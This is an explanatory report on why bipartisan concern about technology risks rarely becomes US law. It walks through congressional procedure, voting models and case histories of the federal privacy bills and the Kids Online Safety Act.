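# Why apparent political consensus on technology risk so often fails to become law

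## How a bill moves through the US Congress, and what agreement means at each step

Members of the US Congress from both parties have warned for years about the risks of social media, the trade in personal data, cryptocurrency and, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them). They have held hearings on all of these subjects and written many bills, but few have become law. Often the two parties disagreed on the details. But some bills with very wide support have failed too, which is harder to explain.

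The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, would have placed a duty of care on social media and gaming platforms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. The Senate passed it on July 30, 2024, together with an update to an older children's privacy law, by 91 votes to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Children online safety bills breeze through Senate in rare bipartisan win* (2024). The Congressional Record shows that shortly before the vote, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, told colleagues that Congress had been debating safeguards for the internet for decades. The bill then went to the House, which had left for a six-week summer break. That Congress ended in January 2025, and the bill does not appear among the new laws in the Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026).

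A bill needs a whole series of people to say yes, and most of them can say no by doing nothing.

### From introduction to signature

This section uses the example of an imaginary bill that would require manufacturers of internet-connected toys to test them for security flaws and report serious failures to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, a guide by Congress's nonpartisan researchers, covers each step the bill would have to take.

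Any member can introduce a bill without anyone else's approval. The sponsor usually looks for cosponsors, colleagues who sign on to show support, but the bill doesn't need any. Introduction is therefore very weak evidence that a bill will become law.

The bill then goes to committee, a step called referral. Each committee has a jurisdiction, the subjects on which it may handle bills. In the House, the Speaker sends the bill to every committee whose subjects it touches and names one of them as primary. The toy bill would probably go to Energy and Commerce, and if its sponsor added a criminal penalty, the Judiciary Committee would get that part. In the Senate, a bill nearly always goes only to the committee responsible for its main subject. In both chambers, the committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides which bills the committee will work on and can stop the toy bill by not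 taking it up.

If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing to take testimony. A hearing doesn't change the bill's text or commit any member to a vote, and a committee can advance a bill without one. Members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber in a separate session called a markup. Chairs rarely call a markup unless they expect to win that vote, so a scheduled markup is much better evidence of support than hearings are.

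A bill that clears committee joins a calendar, a list of measures eligible for floor debate, and many never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills to bring up. They can use suspension of the rules, a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but then two-thirds of those voting must agree (290 if all 435 members vote). Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, to write terms of debate for the bill. The House votes on those terms and then on the bill, each time by simple majority. A majority of members can also force a vote by signing a discharge petition, though members of the majority party who sign one are defying their own leaders.

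Individual members have more power in the Senate than in the House, and leaders have less. The quick way to bring up a bill is by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Telling the majority leader in advance of a planned refusal is called placing a "hold" on the bill. The slower way is to use cloture, a vote to end debate. At least 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 of 100 senators, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow, after which the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. Leaders may have to go through cloture twice, once to start debate on the bill and once to end it. One senator can therefore delay a bill by refusing consent, and 41 can stop it by withholding their votes for cloture.

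After both chambers pass versions of a bill, they must still agree on identical text. They can send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to negotiate a compromise. Conferences have become unusual. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists one conference report per chamber for 2023, and the following year's table lists none. If neither chamber will accept the other's version, the bill stops there, even though majorities in both voted for a version of it.

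Leaders sometimes use this exchange of amendments as a shortcut. The cloture motion for the Kids Online Safety Act in the Congressional Record (2024) concerned S. 2073, a bill about outdated agency reports that the House had already amended and returned. Senate leaders added the act's text to that bill as a further amendment. The Senate can take up a House amendment without first debating whether to do so, which saves one round of cloture. As a result, Marsha Blackburn, the act's Republican lead sponsor, describes three years of work on online harms to children in the Congressional Record under the title *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024).

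The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the President does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in certain circumstances. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. President Biden vetoed 13 measures in 2023 and 2024, and Congress overrode none.

A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end "die", according to text from the tracking site GovTrack reproduced in UCF's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*. The sponsor of the toy bill may reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it starts again at referral, perhaps under a different committee chair. The present Congress, the 119th, ends in January 2027.

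### How often bills become law

Most bills fail. In the 118th Congress, members introduced 10,617 bills and joint resolutions in 2023 and 5,937 in 2024, according to the Congressional Record (a joint resolution can become law much as a bill can). Congress enacted 274 laws in those two years, about 1.7% of the measures introduced. The 119th Congress has enacted a smaller share so far. USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* counts 149 laws from 17,500 bills as of December 2, 2026, almost 0.9%, though the final weeks of a Congress usually add some.

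The enactment rate used to be higher. Ballotpedia's *An analysis of legislation in the 115th Congress* (2019) put it at 3% for 2017 and 2018, and POPVOX (2011) found that Congress had been enacting about 5% of its bills since 1999. These counts include different kinds of resolution, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, though its direction is not in much doubt. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024), using Brookings Institution data, reported a drop from around 828 enacted bills per Congress in the 1950s to 355 across the last five full Congresses.

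The number of laws enacted can understate or overstate what Congress does. Congress often combines the text of several bills into one long law, so a bill can fail on its own while its contents take effect. Roll Call noted that total pages of new law had held up well until the 118th Congress, when they fell too. The count also includes laws that rename federal buildings or authorize commemorative coins, so DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, separated ceremonial laws from substantial ones. By his count, only the 118th of the past twenty Congresses had enacted fewer laws by mid-October of its second year than the 119th.

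Bills in Congress usually fail because members don't get to them or because the people who control the schedule keep them from a vote. Few are voted down. According to USAFacts, 87.3% of the bills in the current Congress went to a committee and never came out, and another 2.4% cleared committee but stalled before a floor vote. Only 71 bills, or 0.41%, lost a floor vote.

Support from both parties helps a bill less than one might expect. Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018) found that nearly 4% of bills with both a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor were getting through Congress, and described this as a ten-year high. That is close to the 3% for all legislation in the same Congress, although Quorum calculated its figure eight months before that Congress ended.

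In the 118th Congress, most measures that passed one chamber still failed to become law. The Senate passed 285 of its own bills and joint resolutions, and the House passed 677 of its own. Of these 962 measures, at most 274, or 28%, became law. A technology bill that dies in committee therefore needs no special explanation, and even the Kids Online Safety Act failed at a stage where most bills do. It stands out for the prominence of its subject and its recorded margin of 88 votes.

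### What members agree on when they agree

"Bipartisan consensus" can refer to at least four different agreements, and each costs a member more than the one before.

The easiest thing to agree on is that a problem exists. At a hearing, every member of a committee can publicly condemn a toy that leaks recordings of children without agreeing on who should fix the problem.

Fewer members agree that the federal government should act. A member may be sincerely worried about the toys and still think that existing consumer law covers them, that the states will do a better job, or that new rules would mostly protect big manufacturers from small ones. Cosponsoring a bill is a rough sign that a member supports federal action.

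Members must then agree on the text, and in technology bills much of the disagreement is over a few legal terms. One is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose California requires toy makers to test every year, and a federal bill requires testing every two years. California's stricter rule stands if the federal rule is a "floor", but gives way to a single national standard if it is a "ceiling". Companies that sell in all fifty states tend to want a ceiling. Members from states with strict laws may prefer no federal law to a ceiling, even if they like the rest of the bill, because a ceiling would weaken protections for their constituents.

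Senators who support toy safety can also disagree about a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only officials, sue a company for breaking the law. Without it, parents whose child's toy leaked recordings would depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to act. Supporters argue that officials have too little staff to enforce a law alone. Opponents expect many weak lawsuits that companies settle because settling is cheaper than winning in court. Senators can disagree about a duty of care too, because it requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm without listing those steps. Their votes then depend partly on how they expect regulators and judges to interpret "reasonable".

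Finally, leaders have to agree to give the bill scarce floor time. The Senate was in session for just under 800 hours in 2024, according to the Congressional Record. A full 30-hour period after cloture would take up nearly 4% of that time, not counting the days of waiting or a second round. At the end of 2024, 785 measures were still pending on the two chambers' calendars. Time is even tighter in a "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Congress returned on November 30 with less than three weeks scheduled, a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown, and a queue that included the defense bill, the farm bill and a ban on stock trading by members. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports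 that earlier in November, House leaders cancelled a procedural vote on two of their own party's bills because 14 of their members were absent.

This shortage makes must-pass bills valuable. These are bills that Congress has to enact, such as the annual defense bill, and members can attach other measures to them. If the toy bill's sponsors get their text into the defense bill, they no longer need separate floor time, and opponents can't easily vote down the toy rules without also voting against military pay. But a small group of leaders and committee chairs settles the final text of a must-pass bill. One determined objector in that group may be enough to get the toy rules removed, and there may never be a public vote on them.

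### Why members speak up for bills that then fail

*Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), by David Mayhew, helps explain why members of Congress may support a bill in public without making the concessions needed to pass it. Mayhew asked how members would behave if they cared only about reelection. They would do a lot of "position taking", which means making public statements, in speeches, hearings or recorded votes, that please their audience. Voters can see these statements but can't easily tell whether any one of 535 members caused a law to pass, so they reward the position rather than the result. On this account, a member can gain nearly as much from a toy safety bill that fails as from one that passes, and has little reason to give up a favored clause, or use up a favor with the leadership, to get it through.

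Mayhew's premise is a deliberate simplification and is easy to overapply. A sincere member facing a hostile committee chair would also give speeches and pass no law, so this behavior is not enough to establish a member's motive. Blackburn and Blumenthal worked on their bill for three years, which looks like more than position taking. The other 89 votes for it are harder to interpret, because voting for children's safety three months before an election carried little risk for most senators, whether or not they expected the House to act.

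Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone is insincere. In his model, every legislator has a preferred policy on a single line and votes for whichever is closer to it, the bill or current law. Because of cloture and the veto, the outcome depends on what Krehbiel called pivots, the members who would cast the 60th vote for cloture or the 67th for an override, rather than on the member in the middle of the chamber. Current law survives if a pivotal member prefers it to the bill.

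In a simplified example that ignores the House, toy safety rules range in strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict). Of 100 senators, 38 prefer 1, 7 prefer 3, and 55 prefer 7.

| Senators | Preferred level | Current law at 3, bill at 4 | Current law at 1, bill at 7 | Current law at 1, bill at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | No | No | No |
| 7 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
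| **Votes for the bill** | | **55** | **55** | **62** |

If current law stands at 3, a majority of 55 senators wants stricter rules but can't pass even a small step to 4. The seven senators in the middle already have the law they want, and together with the 38 who want looser rules, they hold 45 votes against cloture. Those 38 are too few to loosen the rules. Although 93 senators want to change the law, it stays at 3 because they disagree on which direction to move it.

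Now suppose a new kind of toy comes out that the old rules barely cover, so current law amounts to a 1. The middle seven will accept anything between 1 and 5. A bill at 7 still fails with 55 votes, but a bill at 4 gets 62 and clears cloture. In this model, events can make a law possible without changing anyone's opinion, but sponsors who hold out for the strict version will miss the chance. A President who prefers a level of 1 would still veto the bill, and 62 votes would not be enough to override the veto, which takes 67 if all senators vote.

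The model fits some broad facts well, particularly the persistence of deadlock even when one party controls both chambers and the White House. It fits technology bills less neatly. Preemption and private lawsuits are separate disputes, and a senator who is "strict" on one may be "lenient" on the other, so placing senators on a single line leaves out much of the bargaining. The model also assumes that a bill with enough votes will get a vote. *Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) objects that House majority leaders routinely keep bills off the floor when most of their party opposes them, even if the full chamber would pass them. The objection matters for the Kids Online Safety Act, which won 91 Senate votes, far above both 60 and 67, so the Senate's pivots can't account for its failure. The bill stopped in the House, where leaders could prevent its passage without having to win a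 vote against it.

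## Consumer privacy: agreement on the need for a law, dispute over its terms

House leaders have also obstructed two consumer privacy bills, one under a Democratic Speaker and one under a Republican. The United States has federal rules for some kinds of personal data, such as medical records, but no general law on what companies may collect and sell. Members of both parties have called for one since at least 2018.

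### The Facebook hearings of April 2018

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, released a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 300,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about a user's friends as well, so Kogan ended up with data on some 87 million people. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook found out in 2015 and had the firm certify that it had deleted the data, but in March 2018 journalists reported that the firm might not have done so. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described most of this in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Facebook* (2018).

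Two Senate committees questioned Zuckerberg for more than five hours on April 10. John Thune, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, told him that the era of self-regulation "may be changing", according to Nextgov's *Will government regulate Facebook?* (2018). In the House the next day, Greg Walden, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, asked whether internet companies now needed federal supervision, but didn't propose any. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called for a comprehensive privacy law. He also accused Republicans of repealing existing protections and feared this would be one more hearing after which "nothing happens".

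By October, Thune was saying that self-regulation was no longer enough, according to GigaLaw's *At Hearing, Lawmakers Push for Consumer Protections Online* (2018). Leading members of both parties therefore agreed that Congress should address the problem, but they had not agreed on a text. The Intercept's *The Senate Is Afraid to Govern. That's Great News for Facebook* (2018) criticized senators for showing no willingness to make policy. That now looks too harsh on Congress as a whole, since Pallone and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who both attended the House hearing, went on to write the privacy bill that came closest to passing.

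### What California's law changed

In June 2018 California enacted the Consumer Privacy Act, the first broad state privacy law. It gave residents the right to see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted, and refuse its sale. In 2020 voters approved a stronger version, which also created a state privacy agency.

Before California passed its privacy law in 2018, a company that disliked regulation could be content with no federal law. Afterwards, without a federal law, it faced California's law plus any others that states might pass. That gave companies a reason to want a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules.

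Californians now had a privacy law of their own that they could lose to a federal one. In *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (2024), Cameron Kerry, a Brookings Institution fellow who has long argued for a compromise, recalls predicting in 2019 that the state's law could become an obstacle to a federal law. The 2020 vote for a stronger state law made the obstacle bigger, because California politicians can't easily trade away a law that so many voters backed. Californians for Consumer Privacy, a campaign group, later reminded House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) that almost 9.4 million people had voted for it.

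Talks in Congress stalled for more than two years. The Washington Times (2022) reported that by February 2022 members had introduced at least 30 privacy bills in that Congress, none of them close to passing. Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that receives funding from Google, told the paper that politicians didn't see privacy as an issue that wins elections. She listed four disputes, over private lawsuits, preemption of state laws, the powers of the FTC and civil rights. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), Kerry describes preemption and lawsuits as "endgame issues". Drafters had plenty of workable language for both, so the remaining choice was a political one about who would compromise.

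### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022

Negotiations resumed that spring among the "four corners", the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate commerce committees. Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and the Republican senator Roger Wicker reached a deal, but the fourth, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, did not join it.

The resulting bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), would have let companies collect and use only the data they needed to provide a product or service, or for other listed purposes such as security. A weather app could have used a phone's location for a local forecast, but it could not have copied the phone's contact list just because its privacy policy mentioned doing so. The bill's drafters chose this approach, called data minimization, to rely less on consent forms that few people read. The bill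 would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data, which helped win the support of civil rights groups.

The bill gave each party something it wanted on the two hardest questions, with conditions. Republicans and business groups got preemption of state laws on the subjects the bill covered. But the bill spared some of those laws, including an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, and let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. Democrats and consumer groups got a private right of action, though people would have to notify regulators before suing and couldn't sue for the first two years.

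The House committee approved the bill on July 20, 2022, by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents were California Democrats.

Cantwell thought the enforcement provisions were too weak. The original draft would have made people wait four years before they could sue, and she wanted them to have that right from the first day. She still opposed the bill after the committee cut the wait to two years. Her opposition mattered more than most senators' would have, because her committee would probably have handled the bill in the Senate.

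The bill never got that far, because Pelosi would not bring it to the House floor. *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that she opposed the bill in its existing form because it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. She did not object to the lawsuits, and in the fuller text of her statement, published by ACA International (2022), she credited Democrats with winning consumers the right to seek damages in court for the first time.

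California officials had lobbied hard for this outcome. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) told House leaders that the bill's "sweeping preemption" would significantly weaken residents' privacy. Whether Californians would have been worse off overall is debatable. Their own law allows private lawsuits only over data breaches, so the federal bill would have given them a broader right to sue. But the agency argued that it would lack authority under state law to enforce the federal rules, despite the clause inviting it to. California would also have lost much of its power to write stricter rules later. The legal scholar Danielle Citron thought that was reason enough to back Pelosi, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*.

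Many privacy advocates outside California disagreed. According to Kerry, 48 groups working on privacy, civil rights, children's issues and consumer protection asked Pelosi to hold the vote. In Cox and McCubbins's account, House leaders block bills that most of their party opposes. That doesn't fit this case well, since at most two Democrats on the committee had voted no. Pelosi seems to have acted for her state rather than for a majority of her party. Kerry reports that some influential California members would have defied her in a floor vote, so the bill might well have passed the House and gone on to Cantwell.

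### The American Privacy Rights Act, 2024

Republicans won the House in 2022, and McMorris Rodgers became chair of Energy and Commerce. In April 2024 she and Cantwell, both from Washington State, surprised most observers with a joint draft, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It kept the basic trade of preempting state laws in exchange for allowing private lawsuits. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes its preemption as very broad, covering both the Illinois biometric law and a Washington State law on health data.

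This time the two committee chairs agreed, but the others did not. Ted Cruz, now the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits. A House subcommittee approved the bill on May 23, 2024, and the full committee scheduled a markup for June 27. Some Republicans objected to the civil rights clause, even though similar language had appeared in a House Republican staff draft two years earlier. McMorris Rodgers removed the clause from the version she planned to bring to the markup. Many advocacy groups then withdrew their support, and Democratic backing weakened.

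The concession didn't satisfy her own party. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had reportedly warned her not to hold the markup, and word spread that the leadership would not take up the bill. The committee abruptly cancelled the session, as Feiner reported in *A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled*. She might have had a reason to keep the clause and look for votes among Democrats if the leaders had not opposed the bill, but given their opposition, even a successful markup would probably not have advanced it.

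### The Republican draft of 2026

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who had reportedly also opposed APRA, took over the committee in 2025. That February, he and his colleagues set up an all-Republican working group, which gathered more than 250 written submissions and consulted at least 170 organizations. Work on children's online safety then delayed the group. Early in 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the children's safety bills were the committee's top priority and that a general privacy bill would have to wait until they had cleared the committee.

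The committee released the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026, alongside a companion bill on financial data from the House Financial Services Committee. The SECURE Data Act, sponsored by Republican John Joyce, would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and could collect other data that was reasonably necessary for their disclosed purposes. The weather app could therefore partly justify its use of a contact list by naming a suitable purpose in its privacy policy.

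The bill has no private right of action. A company accused of a violation would get at least 45 days to fix it, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. The bill would also override any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording quoted by the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that welcomed the bill. That phrase could reach well beyond general privacy laws. At a subcommittee hearing on June 3, Pallone warned that the bill would invalidate state rules on robocalls, wiretapping and data breach notices, and end a California system that lets people delete their data from all data brokers in one step.

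Members at the hearing split by party over preemption, but some Republicans also had doubts about consent. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Kat Cammack of Florida asked for a "blatant opt-in" before companies share anyone's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he tends to scroll past privacy policies and click "yes".

In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". He saw no bipartisan privacy bill with real momentum.

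### Twenty-three state laws

State legislatures passed privacy laws while Congress negotiated. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed comprehensive laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23 states, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology industry association.

Most of the laws are based on one bill, the Washington Privacy Act. It failed in Washington, but Virginia adopted a version in 2021 and other states followed. StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) reports testimony at the June hearing from Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. She said technology companies had written the original draft and taken it from state to state so that they could one day present it to Congress as a consensus. Her account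 of the motive comes from an opponent, but the laws' common origin is well documented.

States have had their own fights over private lawsuits. Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a privacy bill in 2024 that included a private right of action. He signed a new version in June 2026 after legislators removed that right and rules on designing services for children (ION Analytics). In Massachusetts, the Senate passed a privacy bill 40 to 0 in September 2025, and the House passed its own 146 to 0 the following June (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). The House version would let individuals sue only the largest companies. The two chambers then had to agree on one text. In October, Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include*, was still arguing for private lawsuits in a "future" law. A month later, Massachusetts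 was not among the 23 states with privacy laws.

### Who gains and loses from each bargain

Preemption and private lawsuits are separate questions, but negotiators have usually offered one in exchange for the other. The simplified table compares the four combinations with the present situation.

| Federal law | Companies operating nationwide | Consumer and civil rights groups | Officials in states with strict laws |
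|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, no private lawsuits (SECURE Data Act) | Gain one set of rules, enforced only by officials | Gain basic rights in 27 states; lose stronger rules elsewhere | Lose their own rules but can enforce the federal ones |
| Ceiling with private lawsuits (ADPPA, APRA) | Gain a more uniform set of rules; face more lawsuits | Gain rights people can enforce nationwide; lose some stronger state rules | Lose many of their rules and much of their power to add new ones |
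| Floor, no private lawsuits | Face federal rules on top of state ones | Gain basic rights in 27 states; keep stronger state rules | Keep their rules |
| Floor with private lawsuits (many Democrats' preference) | Face federal rules on top of state ones, and more lawsuits | Gain the most | Keep their rules |

Companies have no obvious reason to support either kind of floor. They may accept lawsuits in return for a ceiling, but only if the ceiling is worth more to them than the lawsuits would cost. Suppose a national retailer would save $6 million a year by following one law instead of 23, and expects private lawsuits to cost it $4 million. It should take the deal, but not if the state laws are so alike that a single law would save it only $3 million.

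The size of that saving is disputed. Jones points to differing definitions, exemptions and consent rules, and a Kentucky business leader told the June hearing that small firms can't manage a separate legal strategy for every state. But in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove finds that the state laws have more in common than not. The industry has a better argument in the 27 states without such a law, because even a modest federal one would benefit their residents. Its worry about lawsuits is also reasonable. The Illinois biometric law lets people claim $1,000 or more without proving any financial loss, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under it. Companies see little reason to support a national standard that leaves laws like that in place.

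Consumer advocates reply that officials can't pursue every violation. They also object to a national rule that lets companies set their own limits by writing a broad privacy policy. Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that even the weak state laws are stronger than the SECURE Data Act. If he is right, the bill would reduce protection in the 23 states that have privacy laws while introducing it in the other 27. Advocates can accept a federal limit on state laws when the federal rules are strong enough, as dozens of groups did in 2022.

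State officials are harder to win over by offering people a right to sue, because they stand to lose the power to make law. They argue that states can respond to new technology faster than Congress, and that earlier federal privacy laws set minimum standards and left states free to go further. In the California State Assembly's *Federal Preemption of California's Landmark Privacy Law* (2022), legislators objected even to Cantwell's privacy bill, which she had written as a stronger alternative. This helps explain why the 2022 deal failed despite wide support. It gave consumer groups something valuable in exchange for preemption, but offered California's government little it wanted. Some state officials are more flexible. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it protected people at least as well as his state's did.

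That condition gets harder to meet as states strengthen their laws. Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire added requirements in 2026. As state laws diverge, companies should value a single standard more, but more members of Congress also have a home-state law to defend. Congress would face the same problem if it tried to override state laws on AI.

Kerry suggested in April 2026 that a change in control of Congress might force a compromise in the lame-duck session. He reasoned that Republicans would want to settle while they still held both chambers, and Democrats would know that the President could veto their own version for two more years. Democrats won both chambers in November. But Kerry noted that similar incentives had not been enough to pass the earlier bills, and the present session is short.

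## Children's online safety: both chambers act, on different texts

The children's safety bills that pushed privacy down the House committee's list go back to a Senate hearing in 2021. That year Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, regulators and the Wall Street Journal. On October 5 she testified before a Senate subcommittee whose chair was Richard Blumenthal and whose senior Republican was Marsha Blackburn.

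In the best-known finding from the documents, 32% of teenage girls in an internal study said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on the other 11 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Surveys like this can't show what caused anyone's distress. But Haugen's main charge, that the company knew its products might harm children and put profit first, didn't depend on the exact percentage.

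### From Haugen to the end of 2024

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July and again in July 2023, but neither version reached the floor. In late 2022, while the sponsors were trying to attach the bill to a must-pass spending bill, more than 90 civil liberties and LGBT groups opposed it. They particularly worried about enforcement by state attorneys general, because a hostile one could have claimed that posts about being transgender made teenagers anxious and sued a platform for showing them.

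The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on January 31, 2024, drew far more attention than either markup. The chief executives of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord testified in front of parents holding photographs of children who had died. When the Republican Josh Hawley pressed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to apologize, Zuckerberg stood up, turned to the families and said he was sorry for what they had been through. The hearing could not advance KOSA, which was in the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction, but it may have helped the bill's sponsors win support. Two weeks later they announced more than 60 cosponsors, in principle enough for cloture.

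They also released a new text that left enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC alone and tied the duty more closely to design features such as autoplay and recommendation algorithms. Several large LGBT groups, including GLAAD and the Trevor Project, then dropped their opposition. The Senate passed the bill in July.

In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version in September that The Washington Times (2025) said "watered down" the duty of care. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's purpose but that Congress had to be careful not to write an overbroad rule on speech, and he suggested returning to it in the next Congress. The sponsors had tried to meet that objection in early December with changes they negotiated with X, whose owner, Elon Musk, was then close to President-elect Trump. The new text barred the government from enforcing the duty on the basis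 of users' viewpoints, and it covered anxiety and depression only when they were clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. Johnson still kept the bill off the floor, either because the wording was not his only concern or because the changes came too late for him to test them with his members.

### Two bills in 2026

Blackburn reintroduced KOSA on May 14, 2025. Its original sponsors included both Senate party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer (U.S. Senate, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2025), but the bill did not receive a markup for almost 15 months.

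House Republicans moved first, with a version that had no duty of care. They seem to have decided that a softer bill had a better chance in their chamber, according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee combined it with 11 other measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved the package on a party-line vote. Democrats objected that it would override too many state laws.

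On June 22 Guthrie and Pallone, who lead the two parties on the committee, announced a compromise. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026), Guthrie agreed to let states pass stricter laws than the bill, which the earlier version would have preempted. The compromise also added privacy protections for minors and a register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data.

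The House passed the compromise a week later, on June 29, by 267 to 117. Leaders used suspension of the rules, so the bill needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 256, and passed with only 11 to spare. Some members voted for it without much enthusiasm. The Democrat Ted Lieu called it "a good first step" in Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted no, partly because New York's attorney general and 44 others had warned in May, before the compromise on preemption, that the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections.

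The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA by voice vote on August 5, along with separate bills on AI chatbots and AI toys, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Senate had already passed a children's privacy bill by unanimous consent in March.

| | House: KIDS Act | Senate: KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address listed harms | Use reasonable care in design features to prevent and mitigate listed harms |
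| Harms covered | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, alcohol, tobacco, gambling, financial deception | Several of the same, plus suicide, eating disorders, bullying, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety |
| State laws | Floor: stricter state laws stand | Also a floor, in the text as introduced |
| Age checks | Required for pornography; for social media, duties apply if a platform "should have known" a user was under 17 | Not required; duties apply if a platform knows, or circumstances clearly imply, that a user is under 17 |

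The bills differ more than their shared use of the word "reasonable" suggests. Suppose a 14-year-old lingers on dieting videos, and a platform's algorithm responds by showing her more and more extreme ones. Under the Senate bill, the FTC could argue that the company should have foreseen that this design would contribute to eating disorders, and should have changed it. The House bill does not include eating disorders among the harms a platform's policies must address. The company would have to offer controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use, and set safeguards to their most protective level by default. If it did so, the algorithm's effect on her eating would not in itself break the law.

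The House bill therefore leaves out the kind of harm that Haugen's documents made famous. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* notes that several mental health harms in the Senate text are missing from both the March and June House versions.

### Why Blumenthal called the House bill dead

Blumenthal declared the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" on the day Guthrie and Pallone announced it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). He objected mainly to its lack of a duty of care. After the House vote, he and Blackburn said that removing the duty would preserve a status quo in which companies treat children as "profit centers", according to the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

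He also told reporters that lobbyists could exploit the confusion between two different bills named KOSA when the chambers negotiated, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Social media companies had recently lost cases over harms to children in New Mexico and California, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the House bill would help them get such cases thrown out.

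Pallone disputed this kind of reading, telling the House that he and Guthrie had written the preemption clause so that states could pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The law firm Pillsbury also says the clause preserves state laws that give greater protection. If courts agreed, it would be hard to call the bill worse than nothing. But a company could still argue that following the federal rules showed it had behaved reasonably, or that a general negligence claim is not the sort of "stronger" state law the clause protects. Settling these questions would take years of litigation.

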